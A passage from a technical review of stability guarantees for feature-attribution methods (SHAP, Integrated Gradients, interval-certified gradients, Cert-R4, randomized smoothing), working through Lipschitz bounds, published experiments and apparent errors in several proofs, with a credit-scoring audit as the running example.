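$$v_x(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\big].$$

A change in income now has two effects. It changes the model's input, which moves the prediction by at most $L$ times the change, and it changes the group of people in the average. If the model's output never exceeds $B$ in size, the change of group moves the average by at most $2B$ times the total variation distance between the two conditional distributions. Lin and colleagues assume that this distance is at most $M\|x_S-x'_S\|$, and the removal factor becomes

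$$g=L+2BM .$$

If the features are independent, the group doesn't change and $M=0$. For normally distributed features with covariance $\Sigma$, Lin and colleagues derive

$$M=\tfrac12\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma^{-1})-\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma^{-1})},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. For two standardised features with correlation $\rho$, this is $\tfrac12\sqrt{2\rho/(1-\rho^2)}$. It equals 0.58 at a correlation of 0.5, 1.54 at 0.9 and 4.99 at 0.99, and at a correlation of 1 it is infinite.

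The infinite value comes from the choice of total variation distance, which ignores how far apart points are. If savings always equal income, then the savings of people who earn 0.500 and of people who earn 0.501 are two separate points, and the total variation distance between two separate points is 1 however close they are. So $M$ really is infinite. Lin and colleagues attribute the infinite value to Pinsker's inequality, a loose step in deriving the formula, but a tighter inequality wouldn't help.

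If the data is normal, raising income by $\delta$ shifts the distribution of savings by $\rho\delta$ without changing its spread. The prediction therefore moves by at most $L\sqrt{1+\rho^2}\,\delta$, and the removal factor for such a pair of features is at most $1.41L$. Real credit data is not normal, so an auditor would have to estimate how fast the conditional distributions shift, which is hard to do well with many features.

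### The bound is vacuous from a distance of $1/L$

Lin and colleagues tested their theorem on a logistic regression, for which $L$ is easy to compute. They drew four features from a normal distribution and generated labels with the weights $[5,0,3,1]$. The steepest slope of the logistic curve is $\tfrac14$, so with these weights

$$L=\frac{\sqrt{5^2+0^2+3^2+1^2}}{4}\approx1.48,\qquad 2\sqrt4\,L\approx5.92 .$$

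An input change of 0.1 can then move the attribution by at most 0.59, which is a weak guarantee for the explanation of a probability. When the output lies between 0 and 1, every contribution lies between $-1$ and 1, and so does every SHAP score. Two attributions can therefore differ by at most 2 in each of the four features, or by 4 in Euclidean distance. The bound reaches 4 at an input change of $1/L$, or 0.68, and gives no information for larger changes.

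For any model that outputs a probability, the bound is vacuous from $r=1/L$ onwards. The bound at radius $r$ is $2\sqrt d\,L\,r$, and the difference between the attributions can never exceed $2\sqrt d$, so the number of features $d$ cancels. The distance $1/L$ is also the shortest over which a model with Lipschitz constant $L$ can go from a probability of 0 to 1, so beyond it the Lipschitz condition no longer rules out any change in the prediction.

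In the four-feature data, two random inputs are typically about 2.8 apart, so 0.68 is not a tiny distance. But Lin and colleagues tested input changes of up to 2, and their bound is vacuous for about two thirds of that range. It actually becomes vacuous at a smaller change than 0.68, because $2\sqrt d$ overstates how far apart two attributions can be. Capping every $|\Delta(S)|$ at 1 in the previous section's calculation gives a limit of 1.98 for four features, which the published bound exceeds once the input change passes 0.33.

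The sharper constant for this model is 2.09, which gives an informative bound for input changes up to about 0.9. If an auditor wants proof that the attribution moves by no more than 0.1, the published bound provides it for input changes up to 0.017 and the sharper one for changes up to 0.048. Better constants would add little, because with a zero baseline the attribution of an input near zero moves by 1.25 times a change in the first feature.

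SHAP can also explain the log-odds, which for a logistic regression are linear in the features. The score of feature $i$ is then its weight times its difference from the baseline, $\beta_i(x_i-b_i)$, and the attribution moves by at most 5 times the input change. The published bound on this multiple is 23.7, and the sharper bound is 8.3. Log-odds have no upper limit, so there is no threshold at $1/L$, but an auditor who used the published bound would still overstate the possible change almost fivefold.

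For most other models, finding $L$ is the harder part. The usual upper bound on $L$ for a neural network is the product of its layers' norms, which can be much too large. If the product is 50, the published bound is vacuous for inputs more than 0.02 apart.

Random forests and boosted trees have no finite $L$, because their outputs jump. When SHAP uses a baseline or averages over other people's data, the exact SHAP values of these models stay constant until some feature crosses one of the model's split points. The distance to the nearest split point is therefore a certified radius. As with LIME's bins, this radius is likely to be tiny, since a model with hundreds of trees has many split points.

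### A bound for most pairs

Khan and colleagues avoid the global constant by using the probabilistic Lipschitz condition, which a share $\alpha$ of the pairs of points within distance $r$ may violate. By their Theorem 1, if this condition holds and distances are Euclidean, then for at least a share $1-\beta$ of all pairs within distance $r$, the SHAP attributions differ by at most $\lambda=2\sqrt d\,L$ times the distance between the points. The share of pairs that meet this bound is SHAP's astuteness, and $\beta \ge \alpha$.

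The probability falls from $1-\alpha$ to $1-\beta$ because of masked inputs, in which some features are set to a baseline of zero. Of the $2^d$ predictions behind an applicant's SHAP scores, only one uses the applicant's real data. The others use masked inputs, which may not resemble anyone in the data, while $\alpha$ measures violations only among real pairs. Khan and colleagues assume that the data distribution extends to masked inputs and argue that $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$ when exact zeros are very rare in the data.

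A small example shows that this isn't true in general. Suppose every applicant has income and savings between 0.2 and 1, and a model gives all of them a score of 0. When savings are masked to zero, the model outputs 1 if income is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The model is constant across pairs of real applicants, so $\alpha=0$ for any $L$. Yet the SHAP scores for income and savings are (0, 0) for an applicant with income 0.499 and (0.5, −0.5) for one with income 0.501. Because no applicant has a value of exactly zero, $\alpha$ doesn't measure how the model behaves on masked inputs, so an auditor has to measure $\beta$ on masked pairs directly.

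The proof has another gap. For each pair of applicants, it picks the mask under which the two predictions differ most, then applies the probability $1-\beta$ to that mask. But this probability is guaranteed only for each fixed mask, which is weaker than a guarantee for whichever mask turns out worst. With seven features, for example, 127 masks keep at least one feature. If each fails on 1% of pairs, with little overlap, together they could fail on every pair. A valid proof needs a union bound over the masks, which replaces $\beta$ with up to $2^d\beta$. With twenty features and a target of 95%, each mask could fail on only about one pair in 20 million. The gap doesn't affect the deterministic case, where no mask fails on any pair.

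Averaging over the masks works better than taking a union bound. A mask that breaks the condition can add to the change in a score only in proportion to its weight in the SHAP formula. If outputs lie between 0 and 1 and each mask fails on at most a share $\beta$ of pairs, then by Markov's inequality a given score moves by at most $2L\|x-x'\|+t$ for at least a share $1-2\beta/t$ of pairs. With $\beta=0.001$ and $t=0.05$, the bound holds for at least 96% of pairs, regardless of the number of features. However, the extra 0.05 in the bound doesn't shrink as the two applicants get closer.

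In *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and the Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models*, Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2024) raise the more practical objection that astuteness depends on the chosen $\lambda$, so an explainer can look stable at one value and unstable at another. They propose a normalised version of astuteness that removes the need to choose $\lambda$.

### Measured changes against the bounds

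Khan and colleagues compared their theorem's lower bound with measured astuteness on seven datasets and four types of classifier. For each combination they plotted both against $\lambda$ and reported the difference between the areas under the two curves. For SHAP with a two-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten-digit images, the measured area was 0.994 and the predicted area 0.553, a gap of 0.441. Across all combinations, the gap for SHAP ranged from 0.043 to 0.761. It was smallest for linear classifiers on two simulated datasets, where the predicted area was already 0.95, leaving little room for a gap.

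These areas don't give the ratio between the proven constant and the true one. An area of 0.994 means that nearly all pairs passed at nearly every $\lambda$ tested, so the test was too easy to find the smallest sufficient $\lambda$. Khan and colleagues also made it easier by setting $r$ to the median distance between training points, so half of all pairs counted as "nearby". An explanation of a probability can change only by a limited amount, and when the inputs are far apart, even a complete reversal may be small relative to the distance. High astuteness at this radius therefore isn't good evidence that near-identical applicants get the same reasons. The experiments on neural networks also used a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, while the theorem covers exact values.

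Lin and colleagues tested the bound more directly on the logistic regression. They took 50 inputs, applied 50 random changes of each size and recorded the largest change in the attribution, which always stayed below the bound. When they multiplied the model's weights by a constant factor, the measured slope grew in proportion, as the theorem predicts. They call the bounds overly conservative in many cases, mainly because the global constant has to cover the steepest part of the model even when the applicant is far from it. Khan and colleagues likewise conclude that their bound can be tightened.

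If the constant is too loose to certify much, the theorem may still be a useful guide to training. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, limits the product of the layer norms and so limits $L$. Lin and colleagues trained networks with increasing weight decay on four datasets:

- 4,898 white wines with 11 chemical measurements, to predict whether the rating was above 6
- MNIST
- CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs
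- Imagenette, ten classes of larger photographs

They then changed each input at random and measured how much the SHAP values changed. For the wines, they computed the values exactly from all 2,048 subsets of features, and for the images, they estimated them from 10,000 or 20,000 random subsets. On all four datasets, more weight decay led to smaller changes in the SHAP values. Accuracy barely changed on the first three, but heavy weight decay lowered it on Imagenette.

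Weight decay can flatten the model and shrink the attributions along with their changes, so smaller changes alone don't show that the explanations became more stable. They probably did, though, because the same trend appeared when Lin and colleagues compared attributions by correlation and by rank correlation, neither of which depends on the attributions' overall size. The test used only ten random changes to each input, or five on Imagenette, so the evidence concerns typical input changes.

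Khan and colleagues got a similar result by limiting each layer's Lipschitz constant during training, which raised astuteness at small values of $\lambda$. On MNIST, a strict limit cut test accuracy from 97.6% to 80.9%, while a mild limit cut it only to 96.9%.

### Local bounds and recent work

The bound can be tightened by replacing the global constant with the model's steepness near the points the explanation method queries. For LIME-like methods that sample close to the input, those points all lie in one neighbourhood around the applicant. SHAP also queries the model at masked inputs, which can be far from the applicant and from each other, so a local certificate has to cover a neighbourhood around each of them. With 20 features and a single baseline, that is about a million neighbourhoods, and a certificate that the prediction is stable near the applicant covers only one of them.

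*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for handling that many masks. The method groups the subsets of features, uses a neural-network verifier to prove upper and lower bounds on the predictions in each group, and splits groups until the resulting bounds on the SHAP values are tight enough. For a network trained on German Credit, it computed exact SHAP values for one applicant in about 20 seconds. It gave exact values with up to $2^{25}$ subsets, and on one dataset with $2^{60}$ subsets it bounded the values to within 10% of the model's output in 13 seconds. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, it produced no tight bounds.

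These limits apply to a single fixed input. An auditor with two particular applicants can compute both attributions and compare them without a Lipschitz constant or sampling error. To cover every neighbour, the verifier would have to let the input vary together with the mask, which would make the limits wider. This looks feasible because verifiers already work with ranges of inputs, but Boetius and colleagues don't attempt it.

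Other recent work measures different things. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) puts an interval around each SHAP value of a decision tree to reflect uncertainty from limited training data. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) define a reliability index from the average change in an explanation under small random disturbances. Their stability axiom takes a local Lipschitz constant for the explainer as given, but finding that constant is the difficulty with SHAP.

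*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves that, conversely, stable SHAP values require a stable model. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so if each value $\phi_j$ moves by at most $\varepsilon_j$ within some region, the prediction can move by at most $\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_d$ there. A lender whose predictions jump between similar applicants therefore can't honestly report stable SHAP values. Stability doesn't make SHAP values right, though. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) constructs Lipschitz-continuous models whose SHAP values are misleading.

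Günther and colleagues also show how bad the instability can be. For a model that predicts heart disease, they compared one patient's SHAP value for age with those of the 50 most similar patients. Some values were positive and others negative, even among patients of nearly the same age. They suggest printing the neighbours' values next to the explanation, which would have exposed the problem in this case but doesn't certify that the explanation is robust.

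## Integrated Gradients and plain gradients, which need a smooth gradient

SHAP's scores change slowly whenever the predictions do. Gradient-based explainers compute their scores from the model's slopes, and a Lipschitz constant limits how steep these slopes are but not how suddenly they change. This is why the gradient could jump between Ana and Ben at the credit model's crease. Most neural networks have many such creases because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

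### One crease, two opposite explanations

Suppose a lender scores applicants on the higher of two inputs instead of the lower. The model needs only one ReLU unit:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

Like the earlier credit model, this one has a Lipschitz constant of 1. On the straight line from a baseline of (0, 0) to the input $(1+\varepsilon,1)$, $x_1$ is always the higher value. The gradient is therefore (1, 0) all the way, and Integrated Gradients returns $(1+\varepsilon,0)$. For the input $(1,1+\varepsilon)$ it returns $(0,1+\varepsilon)$. The ratio of the change in attribution to the change in input is

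$$\frac{\sqrt2\,(1+\varepsilon)}{\sqrt2\,\varepsilon}=1+\frac1\varepsilon .$$

This is 101 for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 1,001 for $\varepsilon=0.001$, so the attribution has no finite Lipschitz constant.

The Shapley values of the same two inputs are $(\tfrac12+\varepsilon,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12+\varepsilon)$, which gives a ratio of 1. Integrated Gradients uses only points on the line from the baseline to the input, while SHAP also runs the model on each feature alone. Either feature alone brings the score to about 1, so the two share the credit.

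The example is extreme because the crease passes through the baseline. If the model is $\max(x_1,x_2+0.1)$, the line from the baseline to the input can cross the crease partway, and the crossing point moves gradually as the input changes, so Integrated Gradients no longer jumps. Near (1.05, 0.95), however, it can still change about 20 times as fast as the input. With an offset of 0.01 instead of 0.1, it can change about 200 times as fast as the input.

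In a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants added in each layer), every crease, where the gradient jumps, passes through zero. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline then equals the input multiplied by the gradient, so it jumps at the creases too. Most networks have bias terms, so their creases usually miss the baseline, and the Lipschitz constant of Integrated Gradients is finite but can be very large.

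### The bound for smooth models

Suppose the gradient is never longer than $G$ and is itself Lipschitz with constant $\beta$:

$$\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(x')\|_2\le\beta\,\|x-x'\|_2 .$$

The constant $\beta$ measures how sharply the model curves, and it is already the certificate for the plain gradient. Integrated Gradients needs one more step. Let $A(x)$ be the average gradient on the line from the baseline $b$ to $x$, so that $\phi(x)=(x-b)\odot A(x)$, where $\odot$ means multiplying feature by feature. When the input moves from $x$ to $x'$, both factors change:

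$$\phi(x')-\phi(x)=(x'-x)\odot A(x)+(x'-b)\odot\big(A(x')-A(x)\big).$$

No entry of $A(x)$ exceeds $G$, so the first product is at most $G\|x'-x\|$ long. For the other product, consider the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line. It moves by $\alpha\|x'-x\|$, so the gradient there changes by at most $\beta\alpha\|x'-x\|$. Averaging over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives a factor of one half, and therefore

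$$\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2\le\Big(G+\frac\beta2\,\max_i|x'_i-b_i|\Big)\|x'-x\|_2 .$$

The slope term $G$ remains even if the model is linear. A linear model's score for a feature is the feature's weight times its distance from the baseline, so the score changes when the feature does. The curvature term covers changes in the gradients. It grows with the distance to the baseline because Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by that distance. A lender could tighten the certificate by choosing a baseline close to the applicant, but the scores would then account for only a small part of the prediction.

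For the four-feature logistic regression on which Lin and colleagues tested SHAP, $G=1.48$ and $\beta=3.37$. With a baseline of zero, the constant for Integrated Gradients is at most 3.2 when the input's largest feature is 1 and at most 6.5 when it is 3. The sharper SHAP constant for this model is 2.1 at any distance from the baseline.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) proves a bound with the same two terms, but only for a single-layer model. The derivation above works for any number of layers, and it uses the largest distance from the baseline in any one feature instead of the Euclidean distance. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture with values from 0 to 1 and a black baseline, the largest distance in one feature is at most 1, while the Euclidean distance can reach 388.

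### Smoothing the network

The obvious way to get a finite $\beta$ is to round off the creases. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU with an adjustable sharpness $k$:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_k(u)=\frac1k\ln\!\big(1+e^{ku}\big).$$

Its second derivative never exceeds $k/4$. Replacing the ReLU in the maximum model gives $\beta=k/2$:

| Version of the model | $\beta$ | Bound for Integrated Gradients | Attribution at (1.01, 1) | Largest error in the score |
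|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | None | None | 1.01, 0 | 0 |
| Softplus, $k=100$ | 50 | 26 | 0.63, 0.38 | 0.007 |
| Softplus, $k=10$ | 5 | 3.5 | 0.52, 0.49 | 0.07 |

At $k=10$ the bound is fairly tight. Between (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), the attribution changes by 3.0 times the input change. But the score is also less accurate, and for this model reducing $\beta$ tenfold always increases the largest error tenfold.

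Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks with softplus from the start. In earlier work, Dombrowski had switched to softplus only to compute the explanation. That doesn't change the predictions, but the attribution then describes a smoothed copy of the model instead of the model that makes the decisions.

They start from the fact that the gradient can't change by more than the largest curvature times the length of the path between two inputs. They measure curvature by the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, and bound its size using the norms of the layers' weights and the derivatives of the activation function. This bound is finite for softplus but very loose. For example, with three layers of norm 5 each and $k=10$, the curvature bound is about 48,000. The same norms limit the gradient's length to 125,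 so two gradients can never be more than 250 apart, and the resulting bound on the gradient's change is vacuous for inputs more than about 0.005 apart.

Dombrowski and colleagues also extend the bound to ReLU networks by treating the second derivative as an infinitely narrow spike. The resulting bound depends only on the weights. Such a bound can't shrink in proportion to the input change, because the gradient of the maximum model jumps by 1.41 between two inputs on opposite sides of the crease, however close they are.

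The theory is more useful as a guide to training. Weight decay reduces the norms in the formula, and a penalty on $\|H\|^2$ reduces the curvature directly. Computing the whole Hessian would take one backward pass per pixel, so Dombrowski and colleagues draw a random vector $v$ and use the squared length of $Hv$, whose average is $\|H\|^2$ and which needs only two backward passes. The penalty applies only at the training images, so it does not guarantee low curvature at other inputs.

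They tested the combination on CIFAR-10 by adding random noise to every test image, with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range, and correlating the explanations before and after. The average correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.73 for the plain gradient and from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients. These are good improvements, but the test did not measure the effect of the worst possible change to an image.

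Bhusal and colleagues smooth the network elsewhere, by inserting a Gaussian blur after its first block of layers to average neighbouring values in each feature map. They also train the network to resist adversarial changes to its predictions. Their theorem doesn't cover this method, because blurring is linear. A ReLU network with a blur inside it is still a ReLU network, so its gradient still has jumps and there is no finite $\beta$.

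The evidence for the blur is therefore only empirical, and it is mixed. With the blur, saliency maps changed less when random noise was added to the input. Bhusal and colleagues also measured how much the explanation changes relative to the change in the model's outputs, where lower is better. For Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, this measure was 7.26 with ordinary training, 9.19 with adversarial training and 8.56 with adversarial training plus the blur. The order was the same on all three datasets and for both explainers they tested, so the blur undid only part of the increase from adversarial training.

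### Measuring the curvature at one input

An auditor with one applicant in mind doesn't need a constant that covers the whole input space. Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, measure how fast the attribution changes at a single input $x$. For any change $\delta$ of length at most $\epsilon$, they state that

$$\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2\le\xi_{\max}\,\epsilon,$$

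where $\xi_{\max}$ is the rate of change in the most sensitive direction, or more precisely the largest singular value of the matrix of the attribution's derivatives. They use softplus because the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero wherever they exist. Without this step, the method would report that the plain gradient of every ReLU network is perfectly stable.

The inequality is valid only if the attribution changes linearly within the whole radius, which softplus doesn't guarantee. For example, for the maximum model with a very sharp softplus, $k=1000$, at the input (1.01, 1), the inequality limits the change in the plain gradient to 0.0045 when the input changes by 0.05. But the crease is 0.007 away, and crossing it changes the gradient by 1.41, about 300 times that limit.

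In Wang and Kong's tests, up to 6.2% of the attributions of attacked images fell outside the bound on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and up to 0.42% on CIFAR-10. They used PGD, a standard attack on predictions, so an attack aimed at the attributions might have found more violations. To correct this, they take one trial step of size $\epsilon$ in the most sensitive direction and enlarge the bound if the attribution changes more than predicted. None of their attacks exceeded the enlarged bound, but it still isn't guaranteed to hold. In the example above, the trial step could go directly away from the crease and leave the bound unchanged. The bound is best understood as an estimate that is usually larger than the true change. For one of the most robust networks on CIFAR-10, it averaged 0.169, while the attacks changed the attribution by 0.024 on average.

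### Smoothing the explanation instead

In *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong (2024) criticise their earlier assumption of linearity as too strict and drop it. They average the attribution over random points in a ball of radius $r$ around the input, which is SmoothGrad with a different kind of noise, and apply this method to Integrated Gradients. The network's gradient can jump at any number of places, provided that no single attribution is longer than a limit $M$.

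As with SmoothGrad, the average changes only through the parts of the old and new balls that don't overlap. If these parts have total volume $V_U$ and each ball has volume $V_S$, the average moves by at most $a=MV_U/V_S$. So far the argument is correct. Wang and Kong then convert it into a minimum cosine similarity, a measure that is 1 for two attributions pointing the same way, 0 for a right angle and $-1$ for opposite directions. With $h$ as the averaged attribution, they give the minimum as

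$$T=\frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2+a^2}} .$$

This formula is wrong because its lower bound on cosine similarity is always positive, although a smoothed attribution can reverse completely. For the model $f(x)=M|x|$ with $r=1$, the averaged gradient is $0.1M$ at $x=0.1$ and $-0.1M$ at $x=-0.1$, so the cosine similarity is $-1$, but the formula gives a lower bound of 0.45.

A change that points slightly backwards turns the attribution further than one at right angles to $h$, so it is a mistake to assume that the right-angled change is the worst. The correct minimum is $\sqrt{1-a^2/\|h\|^2}$, which holds only if $a$ is smaller than $\|h\|$. The same formula appears in their 2023 paper. If $a$ is larger than $\|h\|$, the attribution could reverse and there is no certificate. These are exactly the cases where the published formula gives less than 0.71. Wang and Kong report values between 0.30 and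 0.64 on MNIST and between 0.17 and 0.30 on ImageNet, so the corrected bound gives no certificate for a typical image.

The values are this low because balls in high dimensions barely overlap. On MNIST, with 784 pixels, two balls of radius 3.5 whose centres are 0.5 apart share only about 5% of their volume. For ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, such balls share almost no volume, so the bound on the change is $2M$, the largest difference between any two attributions of length $M$. The radius would have to be about 144 for the balls to share half their volume. This would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.37 to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, which would hide most of the picture.

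The most recent method changes how the explainer uses each gradient. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, follow the usual line from the baseline, and at each step they divide the change in the model's output among the features. Feature $i$ gets the share

$$w_i=\frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}},$$

where $g_i$ is its slope at that step and $\tau$ is a temperature. A high temperature makes the shares nearly equal, so a sudden jump in one slope has less effect.

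Their theorem assumes a Lipschitz model with a Lipschitz gradient and ignores terms that are negligible for very small input changes. With $D$ as the Euclidean distance from the input to the baseline, it limits the change in the attribution to

$$\Big(G+\frac\beta2D\Big)\big(1+R(\tau)\big)\|x'-x\|_2 ,$$

where $R(\tau)$ falls towards zero as the temperature rises. This doesn't prove that the new method is more stable than Integrated Gradients. At every temperature, the limit is at least as large as the one that ordinary Integrated Gradients already satisfies. Myana and colleagues also note that the two constants are generally intractable for deep networks, so they chose $\tau=3$ by experiment.

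The theorem doesn't apply to ReLU networks such as ResNet101, one of the models in the paper's experiments. In the maximum model with $\tau=3$, the attribution is (0.59, 0.42) at (1.01, 1) and (0.42, 0.59) at (1, 1.01). The jump is about a sixth as large as with Integrated Gradients, but it doesn't disappear as the inputs get closer, so the attribution still has no finite Lipschitz constant.

With 50 random changes to each of 100 ImageNet pictures, the largest change in the attribution on ResNet101 averaged 0.69 for Integrated Gradients and 0.000086 for the new method, a reduction by a factor of 8,000. When Myana and colleagues divided each change by the length of the attribution, and the input change by the length of the input, the improvement was only 28-fold. Most of the 8,000-fold reduction must therefore come from the new method's attributions being a few hundred times shorter. On ViT-Base,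 a transformer model for images, the improvement by this relative measure was about fourfold. These are real gains in stability, and the new maps also matched the outlines of objects better than those of Integrated Gradients, so they weren't just uniform.

### Interval bounds on the gradient

None of these methods gives a useful proof for an ordinary ReLU network. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, do so by bounding the gradient itself over a small region, without using second derivatives. They replace each input feature by an interval and calculate, layer by layer, the interval in which each unit's value must lie. They then work backwards through the network to get an interval for every entry of the gradient. For a ReLU unit there are three cases:

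- If its input is positive everywhere in the region, its slope is 1.
- If its input is negative everywhere, its slope is 0.
- If its input can have either sign, its slope could be anything from 0 to 1.

In the earlier example of the maximum model at (1.01, 1), if each input can change by up to 0.002, then $x_1-x_2$ lies between 0.006 and 0.014. The ReLU's slope is therefore 1 throughout, and the gradient is certain to stay at (1, 0). If each input can change by up to 0.01, the difference can have either sign, and both gradient entries could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The method then correctly gives no certificate, because the inputs can cross the crease at $x_1=x_2$, where the gradient changes.

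The calculation costs about as much as four forward passes. Its weakness is that it treats the units as independent, so the intervals grow with every layer and soon become far wider than the true range. Wicker and colleagues therefore train the network to keep them narrow, by adding the total width of the gradient's intervals to the loss:

$$\text{loss}=\text{prediction error}+\kappa\sum_i\big(\text{upper}_i-\text{lower}_i\big).$$

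If the widths reach zero, the gradient is constant and the model is linear throughout the region. The constant $\kappa$ sets how strongly training pushes the network toward zero widths, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

In an experiment close to a credit audit, Wicker and colleagues trained networks on German Credit and on Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, and tested whether small changes to an applicant's data could push gender into the top five features of the explanation. Only the networks trained with the interval penalty had any certified protection against this. The certificate isn't evidence of fairness, because it would also suit a lender who wants to keep gender out of the explanations of a biased model. However, when they corrupted the training labels to make the models biased, the share of the gradient on the sensitive feature revealed the bias more clearly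 in networks trained with the penalty than in the others.

On medical images, too, only training for robust gradients gave non-trivial certificates. On blood-cell images, it raised the share of certified test inputs from 0% to 73% but lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. Training for robust predictions also narrowed the gradient's intervals, but left them about a hundred times wider than training for robust gradients did.

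Wicker and colleagues certify only plain gradients. Their intervals could also certify Integrated Gradients if computed for a series of regions covering the whole line from the baseline to the applicant. The regions could be smaller near the baseline, where changing the applicant's data hardly moves the line. But every region would need narrow intervals, and the training penalty that encourages them applies only around the training inputs.

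### Cert-R4

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, use the interval bounds to stop a model from relying on features that it should ignore. A person or a program first marks the irrelevant features of each training input with a mask $m$, for example the pixels of a coloured patch beside a skin lesion. An older method called "right for the right reasons", or R3, penalises the gradient on the masked features at each training input. The gradient can be small there and large a short distance away, so R4 penalises the largest value it reaches when the masked features change:

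$$\text{loss}=\text{prediction error}+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|.$$

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network. Rand-R4 tries random changes and Adv-R4 searches for the worst one, so both may underestimate it. Cert-R4 uses interval bounds, which can only overestimate it.

A small value of the maximum guarantees a stable explanation and also limits how much the masked features can change the model's output. If the gradient on those features never exceeds $\delta$, changing them by up to $\epsilon$ can't move the output by more than $\delta\epsilon$. An auditor could use this to check that a lender's model ignores an applicant's postcode, for example. Ghitu and colleagues prove a slightly weaker limit, but their argument assumes that a bound on the gradient also bounds the curvature. The maximum model is a counterexample, because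 its gradient always has length 1 but jumps. Their limit still holds, because the tighter limit of $\delta\epsilon$ follows directly from the mean value theorem.

The paper's formula for Cert-R4 also has a gap, because it measures how far the masked gradient can move from its value at the training input but not how large the gradient is. A linear model that relied entirely on the coloured patch would have a constant gradient, so its penalty would be zero. The results suggest that the code also penalises the size of the gradient.

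They tested Cert-R4 on four image datasets:

- DecoyMNIST, handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner
- DecoyDERM, skin images with a coloured patch in one corner
- ISIC, photographs of skin lesions, in which about half of the benign cases include coloured patches
- Plant, microscope images of leaves with a telltale background

In both Decoy sets, the patch gives away the correct label during training but is random in the test. The table shows the accuracy on the group of test images where each model did worst, in percent:

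| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best earlier method | Rand-R4 | Adv-R4 | Cert-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecoyMNIST | 22.4 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| DecoyDERM | 48.4 | 70.8 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| ISIC | 51.7 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 66.7 | 71.5 |
| Plant | 52.5 | 76.0 | 66.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

Cert-R4 was clearly best on both Decoy sets and ahead on Plant. On ISIC, Rand-R4 had higher worst-group accuracy (78.2% against 71.5%) and higher average accuracy (87.3% against 85.4%). Ghitu and colleagues treat these differences as within the noise, which is plausible because Cert-R4's worst-group accuracy on ISIC had a standard deviation of 9.2 points across runs. Even so, Cert-R4 showed no advantage on ISIC over trying random changes, as Rand-R4 does.

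The certificates vary more than the accuracy does. Ghitu and colleagues report that, compared with ordinary training, Cert-R4 reduced the average width of the certified intervals for the masked gradient from about 500 to 0.93 on DecoyMNIST and from 6,700 to 1.3 on DecoyDERM. On Plant the width fell from 4,000 to 89, which still leaves the gradient almost unconstrained. On ISIC the intervals widened from 0.42 to 0.90. Fewer than half of the ISIC images have masks, so there was less mask data for the penalty to use.

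They also divided the width on the masked features by the width on the relevant ones, to see whether the method stabilises the right part of the image. On DecoyMNIST and DecoyDERM, which have artificial patches, the ratios were 0.024 and 0.003, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty was in the relevant features. This selective effect did not appear on ISIC or Plant, where the ratios were 0.84 and 0.91, about the same as for the uncertified methods. Adv-R4 did better on Plant, with 0.73.

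The networks in these four tests were small, with at most four convolutional layers. Ghitu and colleagues ran Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 on two larger pretrained models, ResNet-18 for photographs and BERT for film reviews, but report no Cert-R4 results for either. Wicker and colleagues had met the same size limit with VGG16, a 2014 image classifier, because the intervals become too wide to certify anything in a network that large.

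## Saliency maps reduced to certified lists of pixels

Interval bounds and Wang and Kong's smoothing both try to limit how far a whole vector of scores can move. People who look at a saliency map usually only want to know which parts of the picture it highlights. A certificate for the list of highlighted pixels is possible even for large networks.

### Why a list is easier to certify

In the credit model, take the applicant with income 0.50 and savings 0.60. Her plain gradient is (1, 0), so a list of the single most important feature contains only income. As in the SmoothGrad example, make many noisy copies of her data with $\sigma=0.1$. Income comes first in a share

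$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.10}{0.1\sqrt2}\right)\approx0.76$$

of the copies.

Such a share changes slowly with the input, whatever the model. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how slowly, for classifiers that take a majority vote over noisy copies. If an outcome wins a share $p$ of the votes at $x$, its share at $x+\delta$ is at least

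$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

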